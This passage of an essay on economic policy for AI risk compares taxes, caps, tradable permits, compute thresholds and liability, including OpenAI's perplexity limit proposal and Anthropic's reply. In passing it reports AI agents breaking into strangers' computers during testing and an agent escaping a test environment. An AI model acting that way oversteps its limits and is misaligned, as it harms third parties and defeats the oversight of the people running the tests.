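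The credit is also too weak when strangers get most of the benefit. A precaution that costs $10 million, saves strangers $50 million and saves the developer nothing would still cost the developer $7.5 million after a 25 percent credit. If the developer had to pay for the harm, the same precaution would leave it $40 million better off. The credit changes the decision only for projects that almost pay for themselves, such as one that costs $10 million and saves the developer $8 million.

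*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025) proposes a credit for safety research, an "AI Reliability Credit" for customers who buy certified products, and penalties for developers whose AI endangers the public. Those developers would pay surcharges, and the government would take back their tax benefits. *Racing to Safety*, a law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel on the same plan, proposes spending the recovered money on public safety projects. It argues that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making research on new capabilities unprofitable.

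That will appeal to a government that doesn't want to slow its own industry. But if capability research stays as cheap as before, the price of AI still leaves out the harm. The government also can't take back more in tax benefits than the developer received. Taking back $20 million of credits from a developer that did $500 million of harm leaves $480 million unpaid, unless the surcharge makes up the difference.

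Eyal and Arbel recognise the risk of "safety-washing", in which a company relabels ordinary work as safety research. To counter it, they propose that the US tax authority draw on its experience with research credits, demand detailed documentation and use industry benchmarks. Tax inspectors could probably establish that a developer had spent the money on research. But the leading laboratories themselves struggle to tell whether their research makes a model less likely to harm third parties.

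Credits may still be better than nothing. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argues for rewards during what it calls a "regulatory drought", and suggests that governments also favour verified-safe systems when they buy AI. These rewards would be subsidies in the ordinary sense, on top of any implicit subsidy the industry already has.

### When the developer expects less harm

An ex-post charge appears to avoid the problem of choosing a base, since the government bills the developer for harm that has already happened. Shavell, in *The Corrective Tax versus Liability*, argues that taxes give poor incentives when the state cannot set a rate that reflects everything affecting expected harm. He thinks this helps to explain why countries rely on liability for most harms and use corrective taxes mainly for pollution. According to *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation*, timing would not matter if everyone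 had perfect information, acted rationally and could borrow or insure freely. Guerreiro and colleagues study what happens when a developer and society disagree about the danger.

The model has one developer, N households and two periods, the short run and the long run. In the first period, the developer either releases its AI system to everyone or tries it on a limited number of users. In the second, it uses anything a trial revealed to decide whether to release the system to everyone or withdraw it. Each user does a little harm to every household. The developer also suffers a fraction χ of the harm that one household suffers, ranging from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the same harm as a household).

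The developer is a monopolist and charges users all that the system is worth to them, so the price measures the benefit. Without regulation, the two release rules in the second period are:

society should release if: price ≥ (N + χ) × harm per household that society expects

the developer will release if: price ≥ χ × harm per household that the developer expects

Suppose there are 100 households, χ is 1 and the price is 10. Society expects each user to do 0.2 of harm to each household, while the developer expects only 0.02. By society's estimate, each user does 20.2 of harm for a benefit of 10, so the developer should withdraw the system. The table shows what the developer expects to earn from each user under different policies.

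| Per user, as the developer sees it | No tax | Ex-post tax on actual harm | Ex-ante tax on society's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected tax | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Its own share of the harm | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Expected profit | 9.98 | 7.98 | −10.02 |
| Does it release? | Yes | Yes | No |

The ex-post tax charges for all the harm to households, but the developer expects a bill of 2 per user, while society expects 20. If society is right, the developer will lose 10.2 per user and wish it had withdrawn, but only after the harm has occurred.

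A less optimistic developer would respond correctly to the ex-post tax. If it expected harm of 0.1 per household, half of society's estimate, it would expect to lose 10.1 per user through the tax and the harm it would suffer itself, and would withdraw. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the ex-post tax leads to the best decision in both periods if both sides hold the same beliefs. The tax fails in the original example because the developer's estimate is a tenth of society's.

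The ex-ante tax of 20 stops the release because the developer has to pay it whatever it believes. The optimistic developer also underestimates the harm it would suffer itself, and Guerreiro and colleagues would add 0.18 to the tax to correct this small error. The addition would change the decision only if the price were between 20.02 and 20.2. A regulator that doesn't know the developer's beliefs can tax away the whole price of a system it considers harmful and leave a system it considers beneficial untaxed. A constant rate per user therefore works in the second period, even when beliefs are private.

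### How many people should try it first?

The difficulty arises in the first period, when a trial exposes people to harm but can also show whether the system is safe to release. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a larger trial is more likely to produce an answer, and that each extra user adds less to that chance than the one before.

Now suppose the harm per household is either 0.5 or zero. Society puts the chance of harm at 40 percent and the developer puts it at 4 percent, which gives the same averages as before, 0.2 and 0.02. A trial with 9 users has a 30 percent chance of revealing which value is correct, a trial with 25 users has a 50 percent chance, and a trial with all 100 households is certain to reveal it. Both periods count equally.

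Society estimates that the expected harm from each trial user exceeds the benefit by 10.2. If the trial shows that the system is harmless, releasing it to everyone in the second period is worth 1,000. Society puts the chance of that result at 60 percent, so it values finding out whether the system is harmless at 600. On these estimates, the best trial has about 9 users. The optimistic developer puts the chance at 96 percent, so it values finding out at 960 and wants a larger trial.

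| Tax per trial user | Trial size if the developer shares society's view | Trial size if the developer is optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 23 |
| 26.3 | 3 | 9 |

A tax of 20 leads a developer that shares society's view to run a trial of the right size, but an optimist's trial would be more than twice the right size. A tax of 26.3 corrects the optimist's trial but makes the other developer's too small. If the regulator asked developers what they believed, all of them would claim to share society's view to get the lower rate. With a single rate, the regulator can at best balance the two errors.

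Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose a two-stage rule. If the regulator thinks a system is risky enough to need a trial, it first limits the number of users, in this case to 9. Without a tax, both kinds of developer would rather release the system to everyone at once, so both run the largest trial allowed. In the second stage, the regulator looks at the results and either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The rule achieves the best outcome for society without the regulator having to find out what the developer believes.

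### How far the result reaches

The comparison is with a tax at a constant rate per user, but Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax with a sudden jump can reproduce the approval rule. The developer would owe nothing for a trial of exactly 9 users, and for any other number it would owe all its revenue plus the value it places on the information. Such a tax is in effect a permit that the tax office enforces. Their reason for limiting quantities also differs from Weitzman's better-known one, which concerns uncertainty about firms' costs.

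A more serious limitation is that the model values every outcome using society's estimate of harm, which the regulator shares. If the developer is right and the harm is only 0.02, a full release would bring a net gain of 7.98 per user, or about 800 in all. The ex-ante tax would prevent that gain, as would the approval rule unless the trial of 9 users happened to show that the developer was right. An ex-post tax would not prevent it, because the developer pays only for harm that occurs. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that ex-post taxes perform well when developers know much more than regulators, the two broadly agree, and courts or tax authorities can enforce payment.

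It is also uncertain whether developers are more optimistic than everyone else. AI researchers have given higher estimates of extinction risk than superforecasters. Guerreiro and colleagues themselves cite disagreement among AI pioneers. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed these fears as overblown. A company may still be optimistic about its own product even if its staff worry about the industry.

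The trial has to be informative and reversible. A trial with nine users, or even nine thousand, might reveal that a system is good at writing fraudulent emails, but is unlikely to reveal a one-in-a-million catastrophe. For releases that nobody can reverse, such as a model that anyone can download, the rule reduces to allowing only those with a positive expected value.

Guerreiro and colleagues see Anthropic's invitation-only Project Glasswing as the kind of trial their model predicts. In the worked example, an unregulated developer would not run such a trial, because it bears so little of the harm itself. Anthropic's decision to run one suggests that some developers take more of the harm into account than the example assumes, perhaps because they worry about their reputation or lawsuits.

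Their result becomes stronger when developers cannot pay in full. Guerreiro and colleagues model such judgment-proof firms by assuming that taxes can't exceed revenue, which is 10 per user in the example. Suppose the developer now shares society's view that there is a 40 percent chance of serious harm. The ex-post tax on that harm should be 50 per user, but the developer would pay only 10. It expects to pay 4 in tax and bear 0.2 of the harm itself, so it releases the system for an expected profit of 5.8 per user, although society expects a net loss of 10.2.

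An ex-ante tax would still prevent that release, because it would take all the revenue. But it would fail in the first period, because the tax can't exceed 10 either. A trial user would then cost the developer only the 0.2 of harm that it suffers itself, so the developer would include all 100 households in the trial. A limit on the number of users works as before, since it doesn't depend on the developer's ability to pay.

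### When everyone agrees on the danger

Taxes do better in the model in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024), which has two competing versions of a new technology, either of which might prove harmful. Scientists choose which version to improve, and businesses choose which to use. Under some technical assumptions about research, a tax equal to the expected harm from each version leads to the best choices in the second of two periods. Everyone starts with the same beliefs, so the tax doesn't have to correct for anyone being more optimistic than the regulator.

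Gans then adds two practical limits. Governments may be able to act only against a technology already known to be harmful, and firms cannot pay more than the technology earns. Suppose a business can choose between version A, which is worth 20 and known to cause harm of 12, and version B, which is worth 10 and has a 40 percent chance of causing harm of 12. After subtracting expected harm, A is worth 8 to society and B is worth 5.2, so the business should use A. But if the government taxes only the known harm, A is worth 8 to the business and B is worth 10, so the business chooses B.

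Ex-post liability corrects this choice. The business would pay at most 10 if B proved harmful, so it expects to pay 4, values B at 6, and chooses A. With these limits, Gans finds that liability does at least as well as a tax, a tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on use does better than a ban on research. The exception is harm so severe that even an improved version would do more harm than good, which strengthens the case for a ban.

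The two models reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about beliefs about harm. If developers and regulators share an estimate of the harm, as they might for common software break-ins with known repair costs, Gans's ranking is the better guide. For abilities that no AI system has had before, estimates are likely to differ widely, and a charge imposed after harm occurs deters a developer only to the extent that the developer expects to pay it.

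### Waiting for news

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) addresses how fast AI should spread through the economy, which neither model covers. It compares an old technology with a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster happens, some industries that adopted the new technology will be unable to switch back to the old one. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so it is better to start with the industries where the damage would be smallest and add others as confidence grows.

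In their illustration, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. When it happens, half of the industries using the technology can't give it up, and the damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. The estimated chance of a disaster falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one, and to about 3 percent after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

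Acemoglu and Lensman find that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. They assume that the damage rises with the technology's abilities, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, which a short delay hardly affects. But if the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

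Businesses adopt too early because they count only the part of the damage that they would suffer themselves. The right tax on using the technology each year, as a multiple of an industry's output, is:

tax = chance of a disaster × yearly arrival rate × chance of being unable to switch back × (total damage − damage to the business) ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

If an industry's total damage would be four times its output and the business would bear half of it, a discount rate of 4 percent and growth of 2.6 percent give a starting tax of 71 percent of output. The tax falls to about 30 percent after 20 years without such damage and 12 percent after 40. With growth of 3.8 percent, it starts at five times output, which amounts to a ban. Raising the growth forecast by 1.2 percentage points thus multiplies the starting tax by seven. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty"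 about such values.

The right tax differs by industry, and a single rate for all of them can fail badly. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of social media, where AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Businesses with the least to lose adopt first, so the platforms might adopt before a factory that would do far less damage. A uniform tax delays both, but the platforms still adopt first. Such a tax can be fully effective only if the industries that endanger others most also have the most to lose themselves.

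Their alternative is to bar the most dangerous industries from using the technology until it has a long enough safety record, and let other industries use it freely. Combining this with a tax works better than either alone. The regulator still needs to know roughly which uses are the most dangerous, but not exactly how much damage each would cause.

How long to wait depends on how people learn about the danger. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, they learn as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, somebody has to try it. If dangers appear only in use, society would learn nothing from 40 years of waiting, and a small trial would be better. Gans adds that learning in the laboratory strengthens the case for caution before release. The break-ins of 2026 came to light during testing, so developers can evidently learn about some dangers before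 they have any customers. But that testing also harmed strangers, and a tax or trial rule that began only at release would have missed that harm.

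## Would caps, permits or tradable limits work better than a tax?

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend testing a system in a small trial, then approving or withdrawing it. This limits how many people use the system instead of charging for each user. Economists call this quantity regulation. Energy regulators have used it on a large scale by capping total pollution from thousands of plants and letting owners trade permits under the cap.

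### Weitzman's rule

A regulator with full information could get the same result from a tax or a cap. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) shows how to choose between them when the regulator is unsure what it costs firms to cut pollution. Under a tax, firms cut less if cutting turns out to be unexpectedly expensive, so the regulator controls the cost of the last tonne cut but not the amount of pollution. A cap fixes the amount of pollution, however much the cuts cost.

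The choice depends on two slopes. The marginal benefit of cutting pollution is the damage avoided by cutting one more tonne, and the marginal cost is what that tonne costs the firm. A steep marginal benefit means that the damage from one more tonne changes quickly as pollution rises or falls. Weitzman's formula, rearranged, is:

advantage of a tax over a cap = σ² × (slope of marginal cost − slope of marginal benefit) ÷ (2 × slope of marginal cost²)

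Both slopes are positive numbers here, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost. A negative result favours the cap. A larger σ² widens the gap between the two policies but doesn't change which is better. Uncertainty about the damage doesn't appear because it affects both policies equally if it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs.

Suppose the regulator expects the best cut to be 50 tonnes, where cutting one more tonne would cost $100 and avoid $100 of damage. Each tonne costs $1 more to cut than the one before. But costs are equally likely to turn out $20 per tonne higher or lower than expected. The regulator can order a cut of 50 tonnes or set a tax of $100 per tonne.

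| | Steep damage curve | Flat damage curve |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in marginal benefit with each tonne cut | $4 | $0.25 |
| Best cut if costs are high, or low | 46 or 54 tonnes | 34 or 66 tonnes |
| Cut under the cap | 50 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
| Cut under the tax if costs are high, or low | 30 or 70 tonnes | 30 or 70 tonnes |
| Average loss under the cap | $40 | $160 |
| Average loss under the tax | $640 | $10 |

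With the steep curve, the cap misses the best cut by only 4 tonnes, while the tax misses it by 16. The formula gives 400 × (1 − 4) ÷ 2, or −$600, so the loss under the tax is $600 larger than under the cap. With the flat curve, the loss under the tax is $150 smaller. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that governments whose pollution crosses borders can each use the same comparison of slopes as a guide.

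Weitzman gave the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering each airline to supply a few planes would be inefficient, because some airlines could spare them more cheaply than others. But offering a price per flight would leave the number of planes uncertain, and too few would be a disaster.

### A danger threshold that nobody can locate

AI would have a steep damage curve if catastrophe became likely beyond some known level of capability. A further increase in capability would do little harm below that level and enormous harm just above it. A tax that was slightly too low could let a developer cross the threshold, so a cap on capability set safely below the threshold would work better.

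Weitzman also showed that a cap gains an advantage over a tax if cutting back tends to cost the most in the same cases where it does the most good. This may well be true of AI, because a developer loses most by holding back a very capable model, which may also be the most dangerous one. Under a tax, the developer would then be least willing to hold back the models that most needed caution.

The case for a limit weakens if nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 points on a capability scale, and crossing it would do $1 trillion of damage. Each point in that range adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster, and therefore $10 billion to the expected damage. The threshold is still sharp, but the expected damage per point is constant, so Weitzman's rule favours a tax of $10 billion per point. A cap at 50 would be safe but might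 block almost 100 points of harmless progress, while a cap at 100 would have a 50 percent chance of being too high.

Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) describe a result of Weitzman's that favours taxes over tradable fishing quotas when regulators are unsure how many young fish a given stock will produce. Fish cost more to catch as they become scarcer, so boats paying a tax stop fishing while enough fish remain, whereas a quota set too high lets them continue. The parallel with AI is only partial, because a developer's costs don't rise as it approaches a dangerous capability.

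Better evidence would strengthen the case for a limit. If tests showed that the threshold was between 95 and 100 points, each point in that range would add $200 billion of expected damage, and the points just below 95 would add none.

### Sulphur and carbon

The best-known cap on pollution came from the 1990 amendments to America's Clean Air Act. Congress set out to halve power stations' emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. The government gave each plant allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. A plant that fitted a scrubber or switched to low-sulphur coal could sell its spare allowances or save them for a later year. The programme began with 110 mostly coal-burning plants in 1995 and expanded to nearly all large fossil-fuel plants in 2000. For each ton not covered by an allowance, a firm paid $2,000, adjusted for inflation, and lost one of the next year's allowances.

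US power stations emitted about 17 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1980. Emissions fell below the final cap of 8.95 million tons in 2007, three years early, and were under 1 million by 2023. The cap caused only part of the decline. Cheaper rail freight had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming more attractive, and most of the later fall came from other regulations and cheap natural gas. Because a cap fixes the quantity of emissions, the price can swing widely. An allowance rose from less than $200 in the 1990s to more than $1,500 in late 2005, then fell almost to zero by 2012.

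The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, does the same for carbon dioxide. It covers power stations, heavy industry, flights within Europe and, since 2024, large ships. These sources produce about 40 percent of the EU's emissions. The cap falls by 4.3 percent a year from 2024 to 2027 and by 4.4 percent a year from 2028. By 2024, emissions from power stations and factories were about half their 2005 level, though recession and support for wind and solar power also contributed.

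A cap set too high does very little until regulators tighten it, as the EU's carbon market shows. Governments issued too many allowances at first, and the price fell almost to zero in 2007. It stayed below €10 for most of 2012 to 2017. The EU then created a reserve to take surplus allowances off the market, and the price briefly passed €100 in 2023.

Weitzman's rule favours a tax on carbon. Warming depends on the carbon dioxide that has built up over decades, so one year's emissions hardly change the damage from the next tonne. European governments tried to agree on a carbon tax in the 1990s, but a single country could veto it.

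Both systems relied on a uniform unit. A ton of sulphur dioxide is the same whichever chimney it leaves, and the owners could not redefine it. Both also had reliable measurements. American plants used monitors that recorded emissions every hour. Most European plants calculate their emissions from the fuel they burn, and outside verifiers check the result.

Trading also requires that a cut in one place can make up for pollution in another. This is true of carbon dioxide, which mixes throughout the atmosphere, but only partly true of sulphur dioxide, which does more damage in some places than others. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled against a follow-on programme partly because its trading did not ensure that each state stopped polluting its neighbours. The ruling contributed to the collapse in allowance prices.

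### Permits for computing power

Caps and permits need something measurable to limit. Computing power comes closest, and developers already track how they use it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports how it divides its computing power and plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

Computing power is an imprecise measure of danger. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that different kinds of training produce different gains in capability from the same amount of computing. Better methods also produce more capability from each unit. If efficiency tripled every year, a permit for 100 units would allow as much capability next year as 300 units do now. To hold capability steady, the government would have to know the rate of improvement and cut the cap by two thirds every year.

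For catastrophe, the most important condition is whether harm averages out across developers, and if it doesn't, trading could make things worse. Hsu explains in *Prices versus quantities* that pollution markets keep costs down by moving the cuts to whoever can make them most cheaply. Suppose ten AI developers each have permits for 100 units of computing power, and training a dangerous model takes 500. No developer can train one alone, but if they may trade, the company that values permits most can buy 400 from its rivals. The total is still 1,000 units, but one company can now train the dangerous model.

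A sulphur plant that bought 400 allowances would pollute its neighbours more, but other plants would have to pollute less. If an AI developer bought permits from other developers, their restraint would not make the buyer's model safer. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* similarly concludes that, for regulated goods in general, fixed limits can beat tradable ones when the goods are not perfect substitutes, and tradable limits are never best when the benefits of controlling each good are independent.

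The government could forbid any developer to hold more than 400 permits. Smaller developers could still trade, but the individual limit, rather than the market, would provide the safety. In a market with so few traders, a rich developer might also buy permits just to keep them from a rival.

Weitzman's analysis also gives some support for limits. A tax is more attractive when there are many polluters with different costs, because it leads those with the lowest costs to cut most. If they all use similar technology and face the same surprises, regulating them is like regulating one polluter. The leading AI developers are few and work in similar ways, so a tax has less of this advantage.

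### Trading a rate instead of a total

A tradable performance standard limits the average rate of pollution but not the total. The United States used one to remove lead from petrol in the 1980s. Refiners that put less lead in each gallon than the standard allowed could sell the difference to refiners that used more. This gave older refineries time to re-equip, and the government tightened the standard until the programme ended in 1987.

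For AI, the standard might be one break-in per million agent runs. Suppose two developers each run agents 10 million times. One has 5 break-ins and the other has 15. The standard allows each 10, so the first can sell 5 credits to the second. This is like the feebate described earlier, except that the market sets the price of a break-in.

If both developers double their runs and their break-in rates stay the same, break-ins rise from 20 to 40, but both developers still comply. A performance standard is therefore weaker than a cap, which would limit the total. It would let useful services expand, and it might suit frequent, modest harms if outside assessors could count them. It would not suit catastrophic harms, because one developer's excellent record can't make up for another's disaster.

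Where counting is too difficult, regulators can check precautions instead. Weitzman noted that nobody could easily measure how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but an inspector can see whether the mine has installed the required equipment. An inspector could also check whether an AI developer has sealed its test environment, without estimating how many break-ins the seal prevents. Such a requirement should apply to every developer, with no right to buy an exemption.

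### OpenAI's proposed speed limit

In November 2026, two proposals from OpenAI called for limits on capability itself. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that most AI methods draw on intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next fragment a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, when the model learns from text, and before reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

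Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a test environment. It also said that shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind.

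The proposal lacks most of what made the sulphur cap work. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the post, calls it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh, because a limit can rise and still restrain developers, as long as someone other than the developers decides when it rises.

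Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. The first is that it misses what models learn from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

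| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that forbade a loss below 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Loss can also miss gains in capability over longer periods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although almost three years separate them. But he adds that pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit on loss would restrain developers more now than it would have in 2024.

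Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he argued that changes to training could worsen a model's loss without making it weaker, at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one or disagree about whether a new training method was cheating.

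The third objection is that a limit on pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be riskier. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some of its recent incidents. A sulphur cap would have a similar problem if it led power stations to switch to a fuel with a different and possibly worse pollutant.

Different developers' losses are also hard to compare. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI measures its models on its own internal source code, which other developers presumably can't use. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts.

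Larsen and colleagues worry more about what happens when a limit is lifted. Developers would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. If the limit held back a year of progress, lifting it could release most of that progress at once. Saved sulphur allowances also let emissions rise later, but a year of unusually high emissions is less dangerous than a year of AI progress in a few weeks. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict progress in training methods. They still consider a perplexity limit worth having because it would gain time and set a standard that others could improve.

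Besides loss, Kaplan would measure the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Anthropic has also tried limiting time instead of capability. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that it delayed its next round of pretraining by at least six weeks. A waiting period is easy to check, but 14 days may be too short to find a serious flaw.

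### Thresholds already in law

Some laws already set thresholds for the computing power used in training, but these are not caps, since developers may cross them if they accept extra duties. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's 2025 law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later training as well as the first run.

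These thresholds are easy to apply but soon become outdated. Faisal reports that, according to Anthropic, most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If Anthropic counts operations as California does, those models fall below the state's threshold, although they are far more capable than the models of 2025. Lowering the threshold would cover them, but it would also cover more models that pose little danger. Computing power is therefore better for deciding which models to examine than which to allow.

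### Limits that move with the evidence

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo (2025), who study a regulator that doesn't know how a developer learns about the dangers of its technology. The developer might run excellent tests, or tests that only make it a little more confident each month. The policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the tests are like, is to leave development untaxed up to a firm limit and stop it there. If the regulator is learning too, it should adjust the limit as new evidence comes in.

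The strict limit protects against a developer that keeps finding weak reasons to continue. A tax might not stop such a developer, since with slightly more optimism it would be willing to pay a slightly higher tax. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced limited trials in 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have since adopted them.

Suppose a regulator of AI agents is willing to risk about 30 break-ins at each stage of a release. If one million runs produced no break-ins, the same arithmetic as for rebates would put the break-in rate below about three per million, so the regulator could allow 10 million more runs. If those also produced none, the next limit could be 100 million. After a break-in, the regulator would keep the limit the same or lower it.

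Like a rebate, this method needs honest counts of comparable runs and can't rule out a rare catastrophe, but the regulator doesn't have to put a price on a break-in. Each new model would have to start again from a low limit.

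## Can liability make developers pay for misuse and accidents?

Liability, unlike taxes, caps and trial limits, doesn't require a regulator to judge a danger before anything has gone wrong. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computers and does $3 million of damage, a court can order the developer to pay $3 million, whether or not anyone predicted the break-in. The developer is charged after the harm, and the money goes to the victim instead of the government.

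Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Suppose a hacking test is worth $2 million to a developer, but its expected harm to strangers is $5 million even with every reasonable precaution. A careful developer would run the test under negligence and cancel it under strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil makes the same point about driving. After a crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people.

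### The bill for Deepwater Horizon

The United States tightened its law on oil spills after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the company responsible for a ship or well must clean up any spill and pay for damaged property, lost earnings and harm to wildlife and coasts. Liability is strict, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. The company avoids liability only if the spill was caused entirely by an act of God, an act of war or an outsider whose actions it had taken care to guard against.

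The Act also caps liability. In 2010 a company responsible for an offshore well had to pay the full cost of cleaning up a spill, but no more than $75 million for other damages. The cap doesn't apply if gross negligence or a breach of a federal safety rule caused the spill, or if the company failed to report it. Victims with unpaid losses can claim from a federal fund, which is funded by a tax of a few cents a barrel and in 2010 could pay up to $1 billion per spill.

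In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and oil leaked from BP's well into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. BP announced that it would not rely on the legal cap on its liability for damages, and a judge later found it grossly negligent, which would have removed the cap anyway. In 2016 it settled with the federal government and five states for about $20.8 billion, including a $5.5 billion pollution penalty. By early 2018 BP put its total costs at about $65 billion, including the clean-up, private claims and criminal fines. It could deduct much of this from its taxable income, so taxpayers bore part of the bill.

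Victims recovered so much partly because BP was worth around $180 billion before the spill, whereas a small operator would have gone bankrupt. If a careful company had caused the same spill without breaking any rule, the liability cap would have left most of the losses with the victims and the fund.

The harm was also fairly easy to trace. Everyone knew which well was leaking, chemists could match oil on a beach to it, and fishermen could compare their earnings with those of earlier years. Even so, assessing the damage to wildlife and coasts took about five years. Liability still requires an estimate of harm after it happens, though not in advance.

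### Shavell's four considerations

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and rules that apply before any harm occurs. One is whether companies or the regulator know more about the risk. Liability lets companies choose their precautions, which is an advantage if they know more. AI developers usually do, since they hold the records of what their agents have done. This favours liability for break-ins and other frequent accidents. The advantage is smaller for catastrophes, which developers also know little about.

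Developers' limited ability to pay is often a reason to prefer regulation to liability. A leading developer could easily pay for the damage from a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but no developer could pay for a million deaths, and a start-up might not survive a $50 million judgment.

Regulation also works better than liability when companies are likely to escape being sued because the harm appears late, spreads thinly or is hard to trace. AI developers are likely to escape for these reasons, as the Medicare breach showed. If each victim loses $5 million and one in five finds out who harmed them and sues, a developer expects to pay $1 million per victim. A court could correct this by awarding each successful victim $25 million, but it would have to know what share of victims sue.

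Administrative cost, Shavell's remaining consideration, usually favours liability, because courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to inspect careful companies as well as careless ones. But so few companies build the most capable models that inspecting all of them would cost little compared with the sums at stake. Lawsuits are also too expensive for small losses. A pensioner who lost $2,000 to a swindler's chatbot, for example, won't hire an expert to examine the model.

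Shavell concluded that the best policy is often a mixture of liability and regulation. By his criteria, the case for liability is strongest when a large developer's AI agent harms someone who knows about it and can document the loss.

### Too little to lose

A company's inability to pay for an accident affects its behaviour long before one happens. Suppose an accident would cause $10 billion of damage and the developer could pay only $1 billion. The table shows four levels of safety spending, with all amounts in millions of dollars.

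| Safety spending | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's expected payment | Total cost to developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 5% | 500 | 520 | 50 | 70 |
| 100 | 2% | 200 | 300 | 20 | 120 |
| 250 | 1% | 100 | 350 | 10 | 260 |

Society does best if the developer spends $100 million. But the developer can't lose more than $1 billion, so it does best by spending $20 million, which leaves the accident two and a half times as likely.

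A developer with $5 billion would spend the right amount in this example, even though it could pay for only half of the damage and its victims would bear the rest. The developer would also have no reason to make the accident less severe unless the damage fell below $5 billion, so a precaution that cut the damage from $10 billion to $6 billion would save it nothing.

A rich company can deliberately limit its liability by running its most dangerous tests through a subsidiary with few assets. Courts sometimes make the parent company pay, but victims can't count on it.

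### Damages for a near miss

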